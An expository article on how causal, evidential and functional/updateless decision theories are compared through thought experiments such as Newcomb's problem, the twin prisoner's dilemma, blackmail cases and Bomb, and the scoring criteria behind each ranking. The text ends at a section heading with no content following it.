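# How decision theories are ranked in games with several agents

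## The theories, the games and the two kinds of score

A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several, and the leading ones select the same action in most everyday choices. They disagree when the outcome depends on other agents who can predict the chooser, who are copies of it, or who reason in much the same way. Arguments about such cases tend to end by ranking one theory above another. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers frequently declare a winner without defining what it would mean for a theory to perform well. Sjölander cites a defender of one theory who is "convinced" that it gets a famous puzzle right and two critics who think it gets the same puzzle wrong, none of whom states a metric.

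### Expected utility and three ways to compute it

Under all the main decision theories, an agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an action that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 3.

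The probabilities have to be the ones that hold if the agent takes the action, and this is where the trouble starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also wasted if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying raises his chance of passing. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the general formula so that the dependence is visible:

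$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)\, U(o_j)$$

Here the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, and $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j)$ is the probability that $o_j$ occurs in the hypothetical case where the agent does $a$. On their account, the rival theories are different interpretations of the hooked arrow.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes, as if it had just heard the news, that it does $a$, revises its beliefs accordingly, and asks how good the world then looks. It maximises

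$$E(U \mid A=a).$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the supposed news with an intervention:

$$E(U \mid do(A=a)).$$

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It sets the action to $a$, changes whatever the action causes, and leaves everything else as it was. Sjölander writes the same quantity as $E(U(a))$ and interprets both formulas in terms of populations. If $a$ is smoking, the evidential figure is the average utility of the people who actually smoke, and the causal figure is the average utility that would result if somebody made everyone smoke.

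An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows the gap. A sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she took the $100, then taking the $1 instead would have left her $99 poorer.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family whose members include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT). Its common instruction, in the words of Arbital's *Logical decision theories*, a page on a wiki that covers the subject at length, is to decide "as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm". In FDT, the version with the most explicit formula, the agent still intervenes, but on a different spot. It maximises

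$$E\big(U \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(x)=a)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{FDT}(x)$ stands for what the agent's decision procedure outputs on input $x$. (The full version also lists the agent's beliefs and its model of the world among the inputs.) Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and neither causes the other to do so. If a decision procedure is like a calculation, then everything that runs the same procedure, or predicts it accurately, changes along with its output. The colour of the calculator's case does not, even if by coincidence both are pink.

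Pearl's account gives CDT a way to find causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for finding the logical dependences that FDT relies on. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents would find out what they need to know. So in practice, whoever builds an example also stipulates which other players count as running the same procedure.

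The standard example for distinguishing the theories is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-box") or only the opaque one ("one-box"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

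An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can alter the contents. Whatever probability $p$ it gives to a full box, one-boxing is worth $p$ × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, so it two-boxes. An FDT agent gets the same two figures as the EDT agent and also one-boxes, but its reason is that the predictor's model of the agent works like the second calculator. The three formulas give the same number when the action is correlated only with things it causes.

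### Choosing before or after looking

Theories also differ in how they use observations. An agent can update on everything it sees and then choose the best action, or it can choose the best policy (a plan for what to do on each possible observation) as judged before it observes anything. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, does the latter. The forum post *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* summarises it as maximising unconditional expected utility, without conditioning on observations.

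Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows the difference. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave the $1,000 behind. If the agent sees that the second box is full, both CDT and EDT agents take everything after updating, because they are choosing between a sure $1,000,000 and a sure $1,001,000. But agents who reason this way seldom see a full box. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that such an agent can expect about $11,000 overall, while one that had bound itself in advance to leave the $1,000 could expect $990,010. (The last $10 comes from the one case in a hundred where the second box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000.) An updateless agent acts as it would have bound itself to act, without having to bind itself.

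MacDermott and colleagues combine this distinction with the first one to get six theories. In the table, $A$ is the act, $O$ is the observation and $\pi$ is the policy. In a logical model, unlike a causal one, a change to the agent's policy also changes every other instance of the same code.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $E(U \mid A, O)$ | one-box | two-box |
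| CDT | $E(U \mid do(A), O)$, causal model | two-box | two-box |
| Updateful FDT | $E(U \mid do(A), O)$, logical model | one-box | two-box |
| Updateless EDT | $E(U \mid \pi)$ | one-box | one-box |
| Updateless CDT | $E(U \mid do(\pi))$, causal model | one-box | one-box |
| FDT | $E(U \mid do(\pi))$, logical model | one-box | one-box |

In the fifth row, a causal theorist who chooses policies one-boxes in both versions, because the prediction depends causally on the policy even though it does not depend on the act. So much of what people credit to the "logical" part of FDT in these two problems comes from updatelessness, as MacDermott and colleagues point out about the transparent version. Seeing what the logical part adds to updatelessness requires a second player.

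### The prisoner's dilemma, with and without a twin

In game theory, a game is a decision problem where the outcome of each player's choice depends on what the others choose. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, a player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

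| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One action *dominates* another if it is sometimes better and never worse, holding the rest of the world constant. Defecting dominates cooperating here, since it earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A *best response* is an action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In this game, defecting is the best response to either move. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

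Equilibrium is a property of a combination of moves, and it takes a further argument to show what a rational player will do. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through that argument. Even if the players know the payoffs, know that they are all rational, and know that they all know this, they need not play a game's only equilibrium. The argument also seems to require that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point. In the prisoner's dilemma, dominance gives the textbook answer without this assumption. But a player who can count on the other's deliberation matching its own might wonder whether the off-diagonal cells of the table, where the two players move differently, are still possible.

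The twin prisoner's dilemma takes that thought to its limit. The other player is a psychological twin or, in MacDermott and colleagues' version, a program with identical source code. The two decide in separate rooms, neither can affect the other, and both know that they reason in the same way. (MacDermott and colleagues remark that people hardly ever meet exact copies of themselves, whereas AI systems can, because someone can duplicate their code.)

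Suppose the CDT agent believes its twin will cooperate with probability $p$. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of $2p$, and defecting has an expected payoff of $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is, so the agent defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1.

The LDT agent reasons that if its decision procedure outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and it gets 2, while if the procedure outputs "defect", both defect and it gets 1. So it cooperates, as does its twin, and each gets 2. An EDT agent also cooperates, because it treats its own move as evidence about the twin's. Updating makes no difference, because neither player observes anything before moving. MacDermott and colleagues find that of the six theories they consider, only the two causal ones defect. Updateless CDT, which one-boxed earlier, defects here because in a physical causal model the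 agent's policy does not affect the twin's.

An EDT agent can cooperate even if its twin is imperfect. Suppose the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability $q$, whichever move that is. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth $2q$ to an EDT agent and defecting is worth $q + 3(1-q) = 3 - 2q$, so it cooperates when $q$ is above 3/4. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin game is a Newcomb problem, with the twin as the predictor and cooperating as leaving the thousand. The same calculation for Newcomb's boxes gives a threshold of only 0.5005, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

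### Scoring an act and scoring a theory

In the twin game, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any fixed move of the other player. Yet each member of a pair of LDT agents earns 1 more than each member of a pair of CDT agents. Both are true because the first comparison holds the twin's move constant and the second lets it change. But either fact can be mistaken for proof that one side is right, and much of the older dispute consists of people citing one fact against people who cite the other.

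The clearest treatment is Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*. Greene proposes to think of a decision problem as an experiment, like a drug trial, and to ask what the independent variable is (the thing the experimenter changes). It could be the act. In Newcomb's problem one then holds constant everything that the act does not cause, including the prediction, and observes that everyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 better off than they would otherwise have been. Or it could be the theory. One then assigns different decision theories to different agents, lets the predictor do its accurate work on each of them, and compares their wealth. Followers of a one-boxing theory tend to get a million, and followers of a two-boxing theory tend to get a thousand. Both are perfectly good causal experiments, and for Greene the quarrel over Newcomb's problem is at bottom a quarrel about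 which of them to run. (The EDT agent's own calculation corresponds to a third, merely correlational study, which compares people who one-box with people who two-box and leaves the prediction uncontrolled.)

Philosophers disagree about which score bears on rationality. Greene varies the theory because, once an experimenter has equalised the agents' goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if being rational held some of them back. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out the causal theorists' reply. They can grant that a sensible person who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, and even that someone who two-boxes has prepared badly. But they deny that this makes one-boxing the rational act once the boxes are on the table, because judging an act means taking the circumstances as they are, including any that result from earlier mistakes. On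 this view, the one-boxers' riches are evidence about which disposition to have but don't settle what to do.

That reply seems coherent, and it narrows the disagreement. Someone who holds it can accept every number in a comparison of theories and still deny that the numbers determine which act is rational. But they cannot treat the extra $1,000, or the extra 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, as a score for CDT, because each is a score for an act.

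The formulas themselves can't serve as the score either. Sjölander objects to calling EDT the best theory by $E(U \mid A=a)$ and CDT the best by $E(U(a))$, because both quantities rank acts without reference to the theories that produce them, and because a comparison needs one measure common to all the candidates. The value an agent computes may also differ from what it goes on to collect. A CDT agent that gives its twin even odds of cooperating values defecting at 2, but then gets 1. In an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, fondness for cats is a symptom of an infection, and petting a healthy cat raises an observer's estimate that the person already has the infection from 10% to 20%. Being free of the infection is worth 100 and petting the cat is worth 1. The CDT formula correctly favors petting, at 91 against 90 for not petting, but someone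 who does pet the cat should expect 81.

### Payoff-based and strategic criteria

The measures in use fall roughly into two groups. A *payoff-based criterion* scores a theory by the utility that agents using it collect, whether as an average, a total, a worst case or a margin over rivals. A *strategic criterion* tests how the theory behaves as a strategy among others. For example, it may test whether an opponent who knows how an agent decides can predictably exploit that agent, whether the agent cooperates with copies of itself, or whether it would want to switch to a different theory.

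Each of these two labels covers practices that go by many names. On the payoff-based side, Yudkowsky and Soares measure "utility achieved", Greene writes of "success-first" theories, Sjölander has a "performance metric", and an old taunt aimed at two-boxers is "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene also quotes the philosopher David Gauthier's 1986 standard that a disposition is rational if and only if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative. The strategic vocabulary comes mostly from game theory, where equilibrium is the central notion. In the forum thread *How can we compare decision theories?* one contributor writes, half joking, that the aim in game theory is not to win at all but only to stop the other player from squirming.

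The line between the groups isn't sharp, since how a rule does against copies of itself is also a matter of payoffs. But a rule can score well in one group and badly in the other, as the game of Chicken shows. Two drivers head straight for each other. In the textbook's version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10. One driver, Bob, is known to always go straight. Any expected-utility maximiser who knows this will swerve, so Bob gets 1 every time. His rule is excellent when judged by its payoff against maximisers, but two drivers who both follow it get −10 each.

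Anyone who ranks decision theories by payoff also has to choose the opponents, because no strategy is best against all of them. The same thread opens with an argument for this from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Any strategy that ever cooperates does worse than it could have against a player who always defects, but any strategy that doesn't open with cooperation does worse than it could have against "Grim", a player who cooperates until the first defection and never again.

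Three ways of ranking the theories recur. The *replacement test* holds the other players fixed, puts each theory in turn in one seat, and compares the payoffs in that seat. A commenter on Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* describes it as a template with a blank that one fills with different agents. The *universal adoption test* gives every agent the same theory and compares the average utility each theory produces. Sjölander's metric is of this kind, since it measures the average utility $E(U(d))$ that would result if a policy-maker could set the whole population's decision theory to $d$, for example through education. The *mixed-population comparison* puts agents with different theories in one population and compares their average payoffs.

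All three score theories rather than acts, at least assuming the problem is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what agents do or would do and not on the theory behind it. Universal adoption applies directly to the twin game and gives LDT 2 and CDT 1. The replacement test does not apply to the twin game as it stands, because the players are no longer twins once one of them follows a different theory.

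## Scorecards built from thought experiments

Most rankings of decision theories are based on a list of puzzles. A typical paper describes a problem, works out what an agent following each theory would do, and calculates that agent's expected payoff. After a few problems, it favors the theory whose followers get the highest payoff most often or, better, never get less than the followers of another theory. Each problem is a replacement test in which the predictor or blackmailer is the fixed player.

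Some scorecards fit into a sentence. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, recommends TDT because its followers one-box in Newcomb's problem, cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and give the causal answer in "Solomon's Problem", where an act is a symptom of something bad but not a cause of it. The forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* credits TDT with winning answers to 95% of the Newcomblike problems its author had seen in the literature. (A problem is Newcomblike, roughly, if something in the agent's surroundings correlates with its choice without being an effect of it.)

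### Two worked scorecards

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2023) applies EDT, CDT and TDT to two problems. The paper dates from at least 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Altair had been a fellow, announced its publication (MIRI, 2013). Each agent gets the same causal network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and the theories differ only in how the agent changes the diagram, if at all, before calculating. An EDT agent leaves it unchanged. A CDT agent cuts the arrows that lead into its own act. A TDT agent adds a node for the output of its decision algorithm, connects that node to everything that might run the same algorithm, and cuts the arrows that lead into the new node.

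The first problem is a version of the cat-petting case, with toxoplasmosis as the infection. Let $s$ be the small pleasure of adoring cats ($C$) and $B$ the large cost of the symptoms ($N$). The EDT agent adores cats only if

$$\frac{s}{B} > P(N \mid C) - P(N \mid \neg C),$$

so the pleasure has to outweigh the bad news. Altair doesn't care where the threshold lies. The objection is that there is one at all, since adoring cats makes nobody ill, and a CDT agent adores them whatever the numbers. In the second problem, the prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agent always defects, even against its own kind. The TDT agent's move depends on the opponent. It cooperates if it knows that the opponent also runs TDT, and defects against someone who always cooperates or whose reasoning has nothing in common with its own. So EDT fails one problem, CDT fails the other, and TDT passes both.

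In a footnote, Altair defines the correct answer as the one that maximises expected utility, "which itself is judged in part by our intuition". That is a large concession, because each of the three agents maximises expected utility by its own calculation. In this case, though, the payoffs support the intuition. If an experimenter assigned theories to agents at random, the infection would be equally common among EDT and CDT agents, and the CDT agents would have the extra $s$.

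From the start, Yudkowsky and Soares score decision theories by the average utility an agent would collect if it faced the same dilemma repeatedly. Their list of dilemmas includes some in which FDT agents outperform both CDT and EDT agents.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay, because the rescue has already happened. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, because the driver's judgement of its honesty depended on the same decision procedure it now uses at the cash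 machine.

Another thought experiment is mechanical blackmail. The blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She also has a program that will publish the secret unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents who are blackmailed pay the $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never blackmails it.

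*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015), which introduced the original version of this case, also describes a blackmail problem in which only EDT agents pay. An agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who predicts the agent perfectly, sends it a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Otherwise the researcher sends nothing. The message explains all this. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal, and that if it refuses, there is one, so it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Being the kind of agent that pays just ensures that the message arrives in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

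The table gives each agent's move and its expected payoff, calculated before the agent knows which situation it will end up in.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box: $990,000 | two-box: $11,000 | one-box: $990,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | don't pay: −$990,000 | don't pay: −$990,000 | pay: −$10,990 |
| Mechanical blackmail | pay: −$1,000 | pay: −$1,000 | refuse: $0 |
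| Evidential blackmail | pay: −$100.2 million | refuse: −$0.6 million | refuse: −$0.6 million |

The hitchhiker figures assume that the driver is as good at recognising honest promises as false ones. An agent who won't pay dies in 99 cases out of 100. An agent who will pay hands over $1,000 in 99 cases and dies in the other because the driver wrongly doubts the promise.

FDT agents don't refuse all blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly writes to 0.09% of the agents who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in its hand and the blackmailer's mistake now plain. If the error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the FDT agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, which by their own arithmetic must be a slip.)

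"Functional Decision Theory" partly retracts one of the results on its scorecard. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent. CDT and FDT agents smoke and EDT agents refrain, which the paper's abstract counts as a win over EDT. Later, the paper calls the problem "badly confused" and recommends that philosophers abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation for an EDT agent to worry about. An EDT agent could also notice its own craving, which already provides any evidence that the act would, and then smoke (the tickle defence). The paper's case against EDT relies instead on a version of evidential blackmail, where self-knowledge doesn't help.

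### Why ain'cha rich?

Any such table relies on the argument in the old taunt "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" For Newcomb's problem, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. One-boxers can expect far more money than two-boxers.
2. Both groups want only money, and both know how the problem works.
3. If people with the same aims and the same knowledge predictably do better with one way of choosing than with another, then that way of choosing is the more rational.
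4. So one-boxing is more rational than two-boxing.

Causal theorists accept the first premise. David Lewis and James Joyce, two of the best-known, in effect reject the third, because the predictor doesn't make the two groups the same offer. By the time a typical two-boxer chooses, the opaque box is empty, so she can have $1,000 or nothing, and she takes the $1,000. A typical one-boxer chooses when the box already holds $1,000,000, so he can have $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and he takes the smaller amount. On this view, his wealth shows only that the predictor rewards people with an irrational disposition.

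The case for two-boxing does not depend on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument is false, and give counterexamples. They still defend two-boxing, but on the basis of a different principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality by inventing "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make these followers rich too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we would be right to dismiss that success, because we already know the rule gives bad answers nearly everywhere else. But nobody has shown the same about one-boxing, so dismissing the one-boxers' success in this way assumes what the causal theorist has to prove.

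They also argue that the predictor and the lesion are not analogous. Suppose a CDT agent could make two binding commitments, one to take a single box, in force before the prediction, and one to abstain from smoking, in force before the cancer spreads. She would eagerly accept the first and reject the second, so by her own standards the cases differ. That seems right, but causal theorists already grant that a disposition to one-box is valuable, and the commitments don't challenge their claim that taking both boxes is the rational act once the prediction has been made.

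The disagreement is then about whether the score should include the offers that an agent's disposition attracts. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who actually has the blackmailer's letter does far better by paying, and that someone who can see a million in the second box does better by taking both. FDT agents do better only if the score also counts how rarely they get the letter or how often they see the million. Schwarz agrees that counting this can be sensible. An engineer would want to know it before building an agent to collect as much as possible over its lifetime.

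In 2019 a commenter replied that the situations favouring CDT agents are the unlikely ones. Schwarz conceded that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to compare how well each theory's followers do across many kinds of problem, ignoring how they got into each one. On that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He added that he couldn't prove his test was more adequate.

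Mechanical blackmail with the 0.09% error rate shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Before any letter arrives, the FDT agent's policy is better than the CDT agent's by $100, but once a letter has arrived, it is worse by $999,000.

Schwarz also doubts that anyone needs a new theory to get the good results. A vengeful CDT agent who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay is no better a target than an FDT agent, and a CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. A commenter objected in 2022 that this blurs the distinction between goals and strategies and leaves no standard for evaluating decision theories. The objection is sound as a point about scoring, because a comparison of theories has to hold the agents' preferences fixed. But it doesn't rebut Schwarz's other point, that successful agents in a world like ours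 need not be FDT agents.

### Fair problems, and a problem for every theory

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can do best in every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. They therefore compare theories only on *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why the agent one-boxes. They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which an FDT agent does worse than an agent following a rival theory.

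The word "intuitively" matters because the definition as it stands allows problems designed against a particular theory. In 2021, Joar Skalse proposed a general counterexample to any decision theory.

1. Choose any decision theory D, and set out two boxes, A and B.
2. Before anyone plays, an experimenter works out which box D recommends in this very situation.
3. She puts $100 in the other box and leaves the recommended one empty.
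4. A follower of D takes the recommended box and gets nothing. Anyone whose rule selects the other box gets $100.

The payoffs aren't defined in terms of the player's theory. If the money is in B, anyone who takes B gets it, whatever their reason. So the problem technically satisfies the fairness condition, but D still loses. Since D could have been any theory, every theory loses some problem of this kind.

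D's followers can still do worse than others if they choose by tossing a coin. The experimenter can put the money in whichever box they take less often, or in B if they take both equally often. They then get at most $50 on average, while someone who always takes the box with the money gets $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this difficulty in a footnote, using the example of a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. They consider the game unfair to that agent, and suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent in the corresponding game, "act differently from the CDT agent". Both agents then lose, so the comparison favours neither theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the corresponding game in general, or whether there always is one. The 2019 commenter instead accepts that some environments punish FDT agents as such, and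 argues that this can't count against any one theory in particular because every theory is open to the same treatment. That is reasonable, but it means that a claim that a theory wins has to be about a chosen class of problems, and whoever chooses the class should justify the choice.

Schwarz argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's class of fair problems is tailored to FDT. In a fair problem, the outcome must depend only on the agent's behaviour, but "depend" can be read in different ways. If the dependence is evidential, EDT agents will often do best. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since what the agent gets also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, though not all, but he sees no independent reason to adopt it.

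### Procreation and Bomb

Schwarz's own case against FDT, *Procreation*, involves no hostile experimenter. A man is deciding whether to have children and is sure that it would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, whereas a CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life.

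In 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the comparison gives the two agents different problems, because the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Another commenter that year called the story impossible because the father and son can't have faced the same decision, as the son's existence depends on his choice in a way the father's did not. Schwarz answered that the son only has *reason to believe* they faced the same decision, and asked for a proper application of FDT instead of remarks about entanglement.

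The first reply fails if one runs the replacement test as intended. The test holds the father fixed as a man who followed FDT and had a son, and varies only the theory the son follows. The son exists either way, and he is happier if he follows CDT. The universal adoption test may give the opposite result, because a father who followed CDT would have stayed childless, and the son, who values even a miserable existence, would never have lived. Procreation therefore counts against FDT on the replacement test, but whether it does on the universal adoption test depends on how one scores people who are never born.

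William MacAskill's *Bomb* is the best-known attack on FDT, and *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post, quotes the case in full before replying to it. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor who is now long dead simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulated agent took Right. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

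CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent takes Left, reasoning that if its decision procedure outputs "Left", the simulation did too, so there is no bomb. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option would bring about should take the one with the best result.

The *Defense* accepts that an FDT agent takes Left and argues that this is correct. The agent meets the bomb once in $10^{24}$ runs and saves $100 in all the others, so before the event the policy is better unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. The post quotes a comment that compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it. The comparison is imperfect because the passengers boarded before they knew about the crash, while the FDT agent takes Left after reading the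 note. A commenter under the *Defense* adds that Bomb misleads readers by presenting the scene as real, since it almost never happens to an agent who takes Left. Another asks what the thought experiment could be about if the scene isn't real.

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay by a former CDT supporter, argues that Bomb adds nothing new except more extreme outcomes. One could make CDT look just as bad by promising eternal bliss to predicted one-boxers and offering two-boxers an extra cent. The essay is right about the structure, since Bomb is transparent Newcomb with a horrible penalty. Bomb doesn't lower FDT's score by the measure that Yudkowsky and Soares use, but it vividly shows what keeping to that measure means when the agent can see the penalty.

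One of MacAskill's less famous objections applies directly to the table. An FDT agent one-boxes only if the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose the predictor goes by nationality instead, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. The *Defense* agrees that an FDT agent should then take both boxes. So the $990,000 in FDT's column assumes that the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, while the usual story specifies only that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

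### Which problems to count

The commenter who called Procreation impossible compared thought experiments to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on a piece of code. Each problem becomes a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory passes if the strategy it recommends gets the highest score available. The commenter argued that the problems can be far-fetched, because a theory that passes every test should also do well in ordinary cases, and claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that FDT isn't yet specified in enough detail to run, and that someone has to decide what counts as passing. In his view, FDT fails every test in his post.

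A theory's score also depends on which problems are chosen. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives TDT 95% on the problems in the literature, many of which philosophers invented to make CDT or EDT look bad. A commenter on the forum post *I think UDT is fine* objects that settings with many agents also produce blackmail problems that UDT does not handle, so it isn't fair to use "Newcomb-like" to mean "problems UDT handles properly". In reply, the writer whose sequence is under discussion defines the term more broadly, to cover problems in which other agents know something about one's decision algorithm, and agrees that these include some where UDT performs poorly. Comparing the theories on every problem in a class would avoid this selection, but *the difference between classical evidential and timeless* remarks that this soon becomes impossible as the class grows, unless one adds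 simplifying constraints such as symmetry.

*Problem class dominance*, from a 2014 thesis by Daniel Hintze, is a more careful way to use a list of problems. One theory dominates another if it performs well on every problem where the other does, and on some where the other does badly. Performing well means having the higher expected utility before entering the problem. Hintze argues that TDT dominates both CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT.

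Counterfactual mugging separates the last two. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average, but a TDT agent who has seen tails refuses. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* cites failures like this as the reason FDT and UDT superseded TDT.

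Ranking theories by dominance doesn't require judging how common or important each problem is, but it often leaves theories unranked. In the table, FDT dominates both CDT and EDT. Neither CDT nor EDT dominates the other, because EDT agents do better in Newcomb's problem and CDT agents do better against evidential blackmail. If Procreation is added and scored from the son's point of view, FDT no longer dominates CDT.

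When each theory wins in some problems, ranking the theories requires weighting the problems by how often they occur. MacAskill similarly says that the theory he would want his child to have depends on what the world is like, such as whether it contains predictors. The *Defense* answers that the aim is a theory that does well in all fair circumstances. This answer works only if one theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair circumstance.

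The ranking depends as much on the stakes in each problem as on how often agents face it, and whoever writes the problem chooses the stakes. By the table's figures, an EDT agent finishes $979,000 ahead of a CDT agent in each Newcomb problem and $99.6 million behind in each evidential blackmail, so EDT comes out ahead overall only if an agent faces more than about 102 Newcomb problems for every blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same blackmail story with a rumour of termites and a demand for $1,000. In their version an EDT agent loses at most $1,000 each time, so it would have to face the blackmailer at least 979 times per Newcomb problem before CDT caught up.

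## One prisoner's dilemma tournament scored in several ways

Even people who agree on the problem and the stakes can rank the theories in opposite orders. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory and so had no obvious motive for making LDT look bad, gave an example. Ninety-nine LDT agents and one CDT agent play a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent plays every other agent once. Arbital presents the case as a challenge to the common argument that an agent loses nothing by switching from CDT to LDT, because LDT handles everything CDT handles and Newcomblike problems as well.

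Agents cannot see each other's code, so they cannot treat opponents differently, and each in effect picks a single move for all 99 of its matches. We assume, though, that every agent knows how many agents of each kind are playing.

### Four scores for one game

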